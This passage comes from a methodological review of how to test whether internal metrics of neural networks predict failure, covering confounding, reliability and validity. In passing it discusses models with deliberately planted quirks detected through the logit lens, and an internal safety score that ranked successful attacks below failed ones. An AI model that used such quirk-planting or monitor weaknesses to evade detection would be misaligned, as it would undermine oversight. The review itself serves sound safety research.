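Wang and colleagues also retrained all 80 versions with a different method and related the change in capability to the change in guessing accuracy. The hidden rule is the same before and after, so its complexity cannot produce this association directly. For the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activations into words, four measures of capability and naturalness explained 25% of the variance in the changes in accuracy beyond what tree depth explained. This result remained significant whichever model was left out. For a second tool, a circuit tracer, the four measures explained 16% and the p-value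 was 0.008, but leaving out just one of the 80 models could raise it to 0.23, which is not significant.

### Models that share ancestors

Models from one family usually share an architecture and much of their training data, so they provide less information about a correlation than the same number of independent models. The design effect gives a rough estimate of this loss. If 20 models come from five families of four, and the intraclass correlation is 0.8 for both the metric and the failure rate, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.9. The 20 models then provide about as much information as seven independent ones. For an observed correlation of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval widens from 0.55–0.92 to about 0.10–0.97.

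Subtracting each family's average from the metric and the outcome removes whatever the family members share. Wang and colleagues did this for a second collection of 19 models, which other researchers had built from OLMo 2 1B by planting one of three quirks in each, such as a habit of bringing submarines into military topics. Wang and colleagues treated models with the same quirk as a family and tested whether more capable models show their quirk more clearly in the logit lens, measured by the probability the lens gives to words related to the quirk.

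With family averages removed, that probability had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge (95% interval 0.39 to 0.92) and 0.61 with chat quality (0.13 to 0.85). Both intervals exclude zero, but the strength of each correlation remains very uncertain. All 19 models also descend from one base model.

The training method, which varied within families, was another common cause. Nine of the models had learned from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), and ten from example texts. Within families, a random model trained on pairs outscored one trained on example texts 90% of the time on general knowledge and 96% of the time on the logit lens. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training method accounts for most of the correlation. Their published figures support this for chat quality, where controlling for the method would lower the correlation from 0.61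 to about 0.19. For general knowledge, it would fall from 0.76 to about 0.48, with an interval that just includes zero. The apparent trend across the 19 models is therefore largely a difference between the two training methods.

### Pairs of models as data points

Some studies get more data points from the same models by pairing them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether two models that write similarly also make the same mistakes. Their metric comes from the models' text rather than their activations, but the statistical problem is the same.

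They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than apart:

distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

C is the size after compression, and xy is one response followed by the other. If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 800 bytes together, the distance is 0.8. They then shuffled the bytes of each response, repeated the calculation, and kept only the part of the distance that the shuffled versions could not predict. Since shuffling preserves length and the mix of characters, what remains depends on how the text is ordered and structured.

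The outcome was how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks unrelated to the prompts, corrected for chance. The analysis controlled for how capable the two models were, the gap in capability between them, and how much their responses differed in meaning.

Thirty-eight models make 38 × 37 / 2 = 703 pairs. Each model is in 37 of them, so one odd model can shift all 37, and the pairs are far from independent. If they were independent, any partial correlation beyond about ±0.07 would be significant. Tieman and Markou instead resampled whole models in a bootstrap with 2,000 repetitions.

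The partial correlation averaged −0.216 over the ten benchmarks, so models that write more differently share slightly fewer wrong answers. It was negative on all ten, but the interval from resampling models excluded zero on only four. The published interval for the average, −0.309 to −0.122, comes from the spread between benchmarks. It describes how much the average might vary on new benchmarks with the same 38 models, but not how much it might vary with different models.

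The size of the association also depends on how well the study measures meaning. The average association shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 with two stronger methods for comparing the responses' meaning. Versions of the metric that remove each model's own average from both sides gave stronger associations, from −0.25 to −0.34. Shared ancestry could explain the association, because models with a common ancestor may both write alike and fail alike, and the main analysis doesn't control for model family or provider. Resampling individual models doesn't solve this, because it treats two models from the same developer as independent.

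A practical test of the metric is more persuasive than the correlation. Tieman and Markou used the metric to choose groups of five models that write differently, and had each group answer by majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of equally capable models. Whether the metric detects ancestry or something subtler matters little to someone assembling such a group.

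### Checkpoints and training time

Checkpoints from one training run can produce strong correlations between unrelated quantities, because almost everything in a network changes during training. Saving hundreds of them therefore doesn't make up for a shortage of models. For example, if a model's failure rate falls steadily by 2 percentage points per checkpoint over 20 checkpoints, with random variation of 3 points around the trend, and an unrelated metric rises steadily by 1 unit per checkpoint, with variation of 2 units, the two will correlate at about −0.91. Fisher's formula would give a confidence interval of −0.97 to −0.79. Saving more checkpoints would narrow that interval without showing any relationship beyond the shared trend over time.

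Comparing changes between neighbouring checkpoints removes a steady trend. In this example, the expected correlation between changes is zero. Training many networks and comparing them at the same stage is a better design, although it requires deciding what counts as the same stage.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) stopped training each network when its training loss, the error that training tries to minimise, reached a fixed value. If they had stopped all networks after the same number of passes through the data, the networks would have fitted the data to different degrees, and training loss would have predicted how well they did on new images. Even with this rule, the tiny remaining differences in training loss had some predictive value.

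### Early tests on thousands of networks

The study by Jiang and colleagues belongs to an older line of research on internal metrics, into why some neural networks do well on new images while others do well only on their training images. A network's generalisation gap is the difference between its error on new images and its error on training images. Theorists had proposed dozens of quantities, mostly computed from the weights, that should rise and fall with this gap. In most papers, they had tested their own proposal on a few networks.

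Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 measures. The main set combined three values each of seven hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as depth (the number of layers), width and learning rate. That made 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of networks:

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

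A value of 1 means the measure always ranks the two networks' gaps in the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

They saw that a hyperparameter could produce a high τ by changing both the measure and the gap. Depth, for instance, affects many properties of a network and also affects how well it generalises. They therefore computed a stricter score, Ψ. For each hyperparameter, they took groups of networks that differed only in that one setting, computed τ within each group and averaged the results. Ψ is the average over all seven hyperparameters. These are some of the scores:

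| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness (how small a change to the weights spoils the network's performance) | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm (combined strength of all routes from input to output) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| A measure that detects only depth | 0.362 | 0.11 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound (how much the layers can stretch their inputs) | −0.537 | −0.434 |

A measure that detects only depth scores almost as well as the path norm on τ. Ψ separates them because the depth detector scores well on only one of the seven hyperparameters. The spectral bound came from a theorem about generalisation, but it ranked networks backwards. It still contained information about the generalisation gap, but that information dropped sharply once the analysis took depth into account, so most of it came from depth.

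Ψ is an imperfect control because, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, the one setting that varies within each group can still change the measure and the gap separately. A high Ψ means that a measure ranks networks well under several kinds of change. This makes a single common cause less likely, but it does not show that the measure explains the gap.

### Averages or worst cases

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging in Ψ. They argued that a theory, such as the theory that sharper networks generalise worse, should make reasonable predictions in every setting it is meant to cover. A high average can hide settings where the theory is always wrong.

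"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" tested 24 measures on networks trained on photographs or on pictures of house numbers. Each comparison, called an environment, used two groups of settings that differed in one hyperparameter, such as a depth of two layers or three. Ten networks were trained with each group of settings, which gives 100 pairs with one network from each group. A measure's sign-error is the share of these pairs it ranked wrongly, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its *robust* sign-error is its highest sign-error in any environment.

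No measure had a lower robust sign-error than a coin flip. Each of the 24 measures, including those that did well on average, ranked every pair wrongly in at least one environment. Most measures predicted the effect of changing the amount of training data, but some based on weight norms failed to do so for shallow, narrow networks. One measure related to sharpness predicted the effect of increasing depth from three layers to four, but not from four to five. Almost all the environments where it failed on depth used the photographs, on which the smaller networks overfitted badly.

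They also discarded environments in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from noise. For changes in width, only 328 of 4,000 environments remained. Without this filter, much of a measure's score on width would have reflected how well it predicted random differences between training runs.

The worst case is a harsh standard, because a measure that fails in one environment out of a thousand gets the same robust sign-error, 1.0, as a measure that fails in all of them. Adding environments can also worsen the score but never improve it, so every measure looks bad in a thorough study. Because Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory has a limited scope, they also report the 90th percentile of each measure's sign-error and break the results down by hyperparameter to find the conditions under which the measure works.

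Averages also have a weakness, because they depend on the mix of networks. If a study contains many comparisons of training set size and few of depth, a measure that works only for training set size will have a high average. The two studies also differed in their networks. Jiang and colleagues trained most of theirs with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, while Dziugaite and colleagues did not use it. That difference alone could change which measures succeed.

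Which summary matters depends on the claim. Someone who repeatedly uses a metric to choose among ordinary models cares about its average performance. But if the claim is that the metric explains failure, or that a monitor will work on a model unlike those already tested, even one setting where the correlation always has the wrong sign matters, and an average would hide it. In either case, readers need the results for each model family and each kind of change.

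### Geometric markers modelled on medicine

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) suggest that measurements of a whole network could be used to predict failures before anyone understands its mechanisms, just as doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease long before they understood the biology. They study image classifiers and want to predict poor performance on classes of images that were not in the training data.

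Their markers describe the shape of the activations just before a network's final decision. All images of one class form a cloud of points there. The effective dimension, D, is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies, with more weight on the points that matter for telling classes apart. The utility, Ψ (unrelated to Jiang and colleagues' score), runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has squeezed its clouds more than it needed to. The two are part of a formula for how easily the classes separate:

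N = P · D / [Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)]

P is the number of classes, R is the spread of the clouds relative to their centres, and N is the number of random dimensions in which a straight boundary can still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower N means the classes are easier to separate, so a low dimension helps on the original task. Chou and colleagues hypothesize that a network can reduce the dimension too much, keeping only the few features that its training classes require and losing those that new classes would need.

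They first looked for markers in a controlled sweep. They trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each combination of network type and one of two training algorithms, they trained 48 networks, using four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random starting points. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and reached 88% to 95% on test images. To measure performance on new classes, they froze each network and trained only a new final layer on another dataset.

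Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 performed very differently on the new classes. CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted performance on the new classes weakly and inconsistently, while effective dimension and utility correlated strongly with it across network types, sizes and training algorithms. Keeping accuracy in a narrow range controls well for capability. But each set of 48 networks contains only 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. These settings could separately change the geometry and the performance on new classes, the common cause that Jiang and colleagues warned about.

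The relation also has limits. When Chou and colleagues tested the networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted versions of the original classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Networks with random weights have a very high dimension but generalise poorly, so a higher dimension suggests better generalisation only among trained networks of similar accuracy.

### Two versions of the same network

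The second test used networks that Chou and colleagues had not trained. PyTorch, a software library, offers two sets of weights for each of 20 architectures, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet, the image collection used to train them. Chou and colleagues measured D and Ψ for both sets. If one set was clearly higher on both measures, they predicted that it would do better on new classes. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then tested the predictions on nine other datasets, including images of flowers, cars and skin lesions.

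The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time. (The text of the paper counts 15 architectures with a prediction, but its table lists 14, which fits the 126 comparisons.)

These percentages describe different sets of networks, since 37% matches 67 of 180 comparisons, the number for all 20 architectures. They also leave out an important competitor. For 13 of the 14 architectures in the table, the markers favoured the older weights. A rule that always picks the older weights, without measuring anything, does nearly as well:

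| Architectures | Pairs | Markers correct | Older weights better |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet | 8 | 58 of 72 | 58 of 72 |
| Vision transformer | 3 | 12 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
| MobileNet | 1 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| ResNet-152 | 1 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Wide ResNet | 1 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All | 14 | 92 of 126 | 85 of 126 |

The markers beat this rule by seven comparisons, and that advantage comes entirely from Wide ResNet, the only architecture for which they favoured the newer weights. That choice was correct, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only one model.

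The 126 comparisons are not independent either, because each pair of networks appears in nine of them. Treating each architecture as one observation gives an interval of roughly 60% to 86% for the markers' accuracy, which includes the older-weights rule's 67%. Even this interval is too narrow if the eight RegNets among the 14 architectures got their newer weights from similar changes in training, because they would then amount to something like one observation. Among the other six architectures, the markers were right in 34 of 54 comparisons.

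Both networks in a pair have the same architecture and size, so differences between small and large models can't explain the result. Capability on the original task can't explain it in the usual way either, because the network that was more accurate on that task was more often the worse one on new classes. This makes the paired comparison stronger than most correlations across models, where the better model is better at everything.

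Pairing does not control for other changes between the two sets of weights. The newer training recipes often added stronger regularisation or altered the training images, and users cannot always find out the details. Such a change might compress the clouds and separately make the network worse on new classes. The markers would then indicate which recipe produced a network without measuring the cause of its failures. The vision transformer pairs also differ in how much of the network was trained on ImageNet, which was only a final layer in the older version and the whole network in the newer one. On these three pairs the markers did slightly worse than chance.

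Chou and colleagues also tried several other markers, alone and in pairs, with similar results. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 76%, and some were slightly more accurate than the chosen two. The researchers take this as a sign that many geometric measures contain information about performance on new classes. The same result would also be expected if a change of recipe moved all of these measures together.

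The markers may also be useful for telling when the choice between older and newer weights matters. They yielded no prediction for six architectures, and the published totals imply that the older and newer weights each won about half of the comparisons in those six. The rule of always choosing the older weights cannot abstain in such cases. Testing this properly would take more pairs in which the newer weights have the higher markers, ideally with only one known training change between versions. Medical researchers use a related design when they test whether a treatment's effect on a biomarker predicts its effect on patients across many trials.

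The result also applies only to networks that stay frozen while a new final layer learns the new classes. When Chou and colleagues retrained whole networks on flowers and cars, the older and newer weights reached about the same final performance, although the older ones sometimes learned faster at the start.

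## What psychometrics requires of a measurement

Even a study with plenty of models, prompts and failures can use a metric that gives inconsistent results or measures something other than its name suggests. Psychologists have long faced this problem because intelligence and anxiety, like a model's uncertainty, can't be observed directly. Researchers in psychometrics, the field that studies such measurements, have developed checks to run on a test before correlating its scores with anything else.

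### Noise puts a ceiling on the correlation

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman divided each observed score into a true score and an error, a step that Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, describes as fundamental to classical test theory. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from real differences and not from measurement noise. Spearman showed how noise in two measurements weakens the correlation between them:

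r_observed = r_true · √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the failure rate)

Suppose the true failure probabilities of a set of prompts range evenly from 0 to 1, so their variance is 1/12. A failure rate from k attempts also contains sampling noise, with an average variance of 1/(6k). Its reliability is therefore

(1/12) / [1/12 + 1/(6k)] = k/(k + 2)

The table shows the highest correlation to expect from a metric whose true values match the failure probabilities perfectly:

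| Attempts per prompt | Reliability of the failure rate | Ceiling, metric without noise | Ceiling, metric with reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

With four attempts per prompt and a metric of reliability 0.5, the observed correlation can hardly exceed 0.58, except by chance in a small sample. Adding prompts doesn't raise this limit. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* makes the same point about errors of observation in general.

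Reliability also depends on how much the prompts differ in difficulty. If the true failure probabilities range only from 0.4 to 0.6, a failure rate measured from four attempts per prompt has a reliability of 0.05, and even a noise-free metric can hardly have a correlation above 0.23 with it. A weak correlation on prompts of similar difficulty is therefore poor evidence against a metric.

The intraclass correlation used earlier to calculate effective sample size is also the reliability of a single attempt, which is 0.33 in this example. A high value lowers the effective sample size but also means a few attempts per prompt are enough to measure each prompt's failure rate well.

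Spearman's formula estimates the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 for the metric and 0.67 for the failure rates, an observed 0.40 becomes 0.69. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker cautions that the correction doesn't improve a measure's predictive power and that the corrected value is unsuitable for significance tests. Someone who uses the metric to monitor a model will see its noisy values, so 0.69 would overstate how well the monitor works. Correcting only for noise in the failure rates makes more sense, because that noise comes from the study and not from the monitor. This gives 0.40/√0.67 = 0.49.

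A correlation well above the ceiling is a warning sign. The formula assumes that errors in the metric are unrelated to errors in the failure rate. Shared bias violates that assumption, and so does computing the metric and the failure rate from the same attempts. Circular selection can also push a correlation past the ceiling. Vul and colleagues came to suspect the brain imaging results because the reported correlations exceeded it.

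### How repeatable interpretability scores are

To estimate a metric's reliability, a researcher has to measure the same thing repeatedly while changing something that should not affect the result. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) did this for automated interpretability scores, which rate the output of sparse autoencoders. These tools break a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which responds to certain texts. One language model describes a feature in words, based on texts that activate it. Another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active, and better predictions receive a higher score.

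They scored between 100 and 267 features per experiment in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used four scoring methods. *Simulation* predicts how active the feature is at each token, *detection* picks out the texts that activate it, *fuzzing* checks whether marked tokens match the description, and *purity* measures whether strong activations occur only for the described concept. These are the intraclass correlations, with Pythia first and Apertus second. Here they measure the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

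| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of texts from one collection | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

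By the usual convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. Rewording the description made little difference to the simulation and detection scores. But drawing different texts from the same collection left almost no agreement about which features were interpretable.

This instability did not appear in the average scores. On Pythia, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. But for every scoring method except fuzzing, the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another at about the rate expected by chance, or below it. Researchers often use these scores to compare autoencoder designs, but the design accounted for at most 11% of the variance in scores.

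Disagreement between collections of texts can reflect a real difference rather than noise, for example when a feature responds only to computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that this can't explain the poor agreement between two collections of general web text. It also can't explain disagreement between random draws from one collection. However, a low intraclass correlation can also mean that the features differ little in how interpretable they are, just as failure rates are unreliable when all prompts are about equally hard.

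Averaging over repeated draws improves reliability if there is something consistent to measure. If one draw has reliability ρ, the average of n draws has reliability

nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Detection would need 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75. Averaging would not help simulation or purity, where ρ is about zero.

van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several random draws and treating the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. They make clear that passing this check does not show that the scores measure interpretability.

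### Predicting an outcome and measuring a property

Counting the tokens in a response gives the same number every time, but that doesn't make response length a measure of uncertainty. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes between how well a test predicts an outcome (criterion validity) and whether it measures the property it is named after (construct validity).

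In their example, scores on a test called X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the claim is only that X predicts sweating, the coefficient and a description of the study are enough. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat more when they fail.

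Further evidence can help separate these explanations. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with how tense other students consider the person and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals. These weak correlations count against ambition as the explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called a property's expected relations to other variables its nomological network. They argued that a claim to measure the property means little until someone states this network clearly enough for others to test.

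The claim that token entropy correlates 0.50 with failure is about criterion validity. Claiming that token entropy measures the model's uncertainty requires a separate network of predictions about how entropy should behave. For example, entropy should fall when the prompt supplies the missing fact and rise when the prompt omits information needed for the answer. It should change little when the model gives the same answer in more words.

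Cronbach and Meehl also used correlations to limit how much of a test's variance can reflect the property it is meant to measure. If creativity is independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Eigenscore correlated 0.894 with response length. By the same reasoning, about 80% of its variance is irrelevant to any property that is independent of length. Uncertainty may not be independent of length, because a model that is unsure may also write more.

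A measurement can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first supported it. People first accepted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt. They came to trust thermometers over touch because the readings were more consistent and fitted other regularities, such as stable melting points. An internal metric could likewise become more reliable than the judge model that supplied its first failure labels. But a disagreement between the two doesn't show which is wrong, so the metric would need independent support, such as greater consistency and a fit with other regularities.

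A metric can have either type of validity without the other. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that an internal score distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well but usually ranked successful attacks below failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.22. Conversely, response length can predict failure without measuring confusion.

Criterion validity is enough for an engineer who wants to catch failures on a fixed stream of prompts. Construct validity matters more when conditions change, because an engineer who doesn't understand what the metric measures has no reason to expect it to keep working. Ishraq and colleagues' difficulty signal, for example, worked well on one set of problems and did worse than chance on another.

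### Separating the property from the method

Two measurements may correlate because they measure the same property or because they use the same method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring at least two properties with at least two methods and examining all the correlations together.

Here is an invented matrix for uncertainty and effort. The methods are a probe and the model's own rating from 0 to 9, and the values in brackets are reliabilities:

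| | Uncertainty, probe | Effort, probe | Uncertainty, rating | Effort, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Effort, probe | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Uncertainty, rating | 0.45 | 0.35 | (0.80) | |
| Effort, rating | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | (0.75) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. **Different measurements of one property should correlate.** The two measures of uncertainty correlate at 0.45 and the two measures of effort at 0.40, so the matrix passes. This is convergent validity.
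2. **These correlations should exceed those between different properties measured by different methods.** Those are 0.35 and 0.30, so the matrix passes by a small margin.
3. **They should also exceed the correlations between different properties measured by the same method.** Those are 0.70 for the probes and 0.60 for the ratings, so the matrix fails.
4. **The properties should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method.** Testing this takes at least three properties.

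The last three requirements test discriminant validity, or whether a measure distinguishes the property it is meant to measure from other properties. The full matrix shows that the probe's scores correlate more strongly with another probe's scores than the 0.45 found for uncertainty, perhaps because both probes respond to length or topic. A researcher who had computed only the 0.45 correlation might have concluded that the probe measures uncertainty.

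Campbell and Fiske found that most published tests did badly on these requirements. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, collected similar data on language models. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At every turn of 100 conversations per model, they also asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9, without keeping the question in the conversation.

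The ratings hardly tracked the probes' scores from just before the question. They tracked the scores at the start of the answer better, but even there a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. With four probes, chance would give about eight. Ratings of different states correlated at 0.23 on average, while the corresponding probe scores did not correlate positively on average before the question and barely correlated after it.

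These results alone can't show whether the probes or the ratings are at fault. Martorell and Bianchi blame the ratings, because the probes passed two tests. For every probe, when the researchers pushed a model's activations along the probe's direction, a judge model detected the intended change in tone more often than chance. Responses written under instructions to sound happy, bored and so on also shifted the probe scores as expected. But both tests concern the tone of the text, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may measure expressed emotion rather than a separate internal state.

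Reliability and validity both require measurements to agree. Campbell and Fiske place them on a scale that runs from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different methods (validity). Two probes trained the same way on neighbouring layers are close to the reliability end, so their agreement is little evidence of what they measure. Different kinds of probe can disagree. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared ways of identifying the language a multilingual model uses internally. Probes that translate activations into words showed a stronger bias towards English than a probe that reads the activations directly.

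Failure rates need the same scrutiny when they are used to measure something broader, such as poor reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies these ideas to benchmarks. Benchmarks of one ability should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with benchmarks of other abilities.

### Equal scores in different models

Comparing scores between groups requires measurement invariance, meaning that the score has the same relation to the property in every group. A common way to express this relation is

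score = intercept + loading × property + noise

Suppose the intercept is 0 and the loading is 1 in model A, but they are 0.5 and 2 in model B. Ignoring noise, a score of 1 means the property is at 1 in model A but only 0.25 in model B. The score ranks attempts correctly within each model, but using it to rank the two models, or using one alarm threshold for both, could give the wrong answer.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must test for invariance before comparing populations, such as people and language models. It also describes weaker forms of invariance, such as metric invariance, which requires equal loadings but allows different intercepts. A one-point rise in score then means the same change in the measured trait in both populations, but equal scores need not mean equal levels of the trait.

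Projections onto a direction or set of directions in activation space are especially hard to compare. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how far various directions lie within a small subspace associated with moral content, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline was a set of random directions that matched the spread of each model's activations. Only 5% of these random directions scored above 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B, and only 5% scored above 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B. A projection of 0.60 is therefore unusually high for Llama but not for Qwen.

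The difference comes from a few very large activations. The highest-variance dimension accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen's activations and 32% in Llama's, so most random directions drawn this way are roughly parallel. Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaling every dimension to the same variance and recomputing both the directions and the baseline. Comparing a projection with its own model's baseline makes the numbers easier to interpret, but does not show that the subspace plays the same role in both models.

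### Estimating difficulty from other models

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of test questions and the ability of those who answer them on one scale. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the simplest version, the Rasch model:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / [1 + e^−(θ − b)]

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. A common extension multiplies (θ − b) by a discrimination value, which is higher for questions that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

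Researchers can use this to control for prompt difficulty. They can estimate b from other models' answers, then test whether the internal metric predicts failures of the model under study among prompts with similar b. The estimate doesn't reuse the outcomes that the metric has to predict.

Estimates of a question's difficulty, b, can be imprecise. If n models with ability close to that difficulty each answer the question once, the standard error of b is at least 2/√n. With 20 models, a question that appears to give an average model a 50% chance of answering correctly could have a true chance anywhere from 29% to 71%. With 200 models, the range is 43% to 57%. Controlling for an imprecise b leaves residual confounding.

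In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) extract more information from each model by using the probability it gives the correct option, where available. They combine these probabilities with right-or-wrong answers from other models. In their simulations, adding models with probabilities improved difficulty estimates more than adding models with only right-or-wrong answers. The method assumes that both kinds of response have the same expected value. When they combined two public leaderboards, estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two evaluation procedures.

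A larger problem is that difficulty can be specific to a model. Suppose model A succeeds 90% of the time on a history question and 10% of the time on an algebra question, while model B does the reverse. The Rasch model gives the two questions equal difficulty and the two models equal ability, so it predicts a 50% chance of success in all four cases. A metric that detects only the topic, and nothing about how an attempt is going, could still predict model A's failures very well after controlling for difficulty b.

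Real questions also change difficulty between groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that, on average, 48% of the tested questions in MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, differed significantly in relative difficulty between English and another language. The figure was 32% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Difficulty estimated from other models is a useful control, but it can't replace a within-prompt comparison or a strong prompt-only baseline trained on the model's own failures.

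### Testing the instrument on known cases

If a metric shows no sign of a property, the property may be absent or the metric may be unable to detect it. Reblitz-Richardson encountered this problem while studying what leads models to refuse requests. Just before OLMo-3 began its reply, directions known to represent moral content had projections of only 0.40 to 0.47 onto the moral subspace, while about 5% of random directions exceeded 0.557. A low projection at that point was therefore not evidence that another direction was unrelated to morality.

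The activations at that token varied in few directions. The participation ratio estimates their number from the variances λ along the main directions of variation:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The effective dimensionality was 14.7 at that token, compared with at least 40 at tokens in the request itself. A random direction in 14.7 dimensions should have a projection of about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 onto a three-dimensional subspace, so the known moral directions looked like typical random ones.

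The study describes six such failures. Several have close parallels in failure prediction:

- **Parts that don't add up.** A method for dividing a direction's strength among attention heads overstated the total about threefold in OLMo-3, because it ignored a rescaling step. Checking that the parts add up to the measured total catches this, provided that the check rejects totals that are too high as well as too low.
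- **An outcome with no room to change.** An intervention gave erratic results when the outcome was already near its maximum. A study of failures has the same difficulty if a model almost always succeeds.
- **Measuring too late.** An apparent difference between two models disappeared as evidence once it became clear that one had already made its decision before the layer measured. Reblitz-Richardson recommends stating where each measurement falls relative to the layer at which the model commits to a decision.

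A similar check for an uncertainty metric would include questions about invented people, which no model can answer from knowledge, and easy questions that the model always gets right. If the metric can't separate these, its failure to predict mistakes elsewhere is little evidence about whether the activations contain information that could predict them. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because wording alone may make the two kinds of question easy to tell apart.

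The evidence for these particular checks is limited. They come from one research programme with four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of those models. Testing instruments on known cases has much broader support, but the thresholds may need to change for other models and metrics.

### Do these methods apply to models?

Psychometrics developed around populations of people, and Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people". Language models are not a random sample from a stable population, and a score named after a human trait, such as "anxiety", may not reflect a common property. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* therefore warns against interpreting models' scores on human tests as if they meant the same thing as people's scores.

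This is a strong objection to importing human tests and their norms, but most of the checks here don't require people. A researcher can estimate the reliability of a failure rate for a single model, because it depends on variation between prompts. Campbell and Fiske applied their matrix to an experiment on rats, in which hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when an activity wheel measured both. That correlation was about as high as the reliability of either measurement, so the wheel barely distinguished hunger from thirst. Likewise, if the scores of two probes correlate about as highly as the reliability of either probe, the probes barely distinguish the properties they are meant to measure.

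Models are also easier to measure repeatedly than people. Takayama and Shimizu point out that a person may remember a question, while a researcher can ask a fixed model the same question in separate sessions. This makes independent answers easier to obtain, though it doesn't guarantee them.

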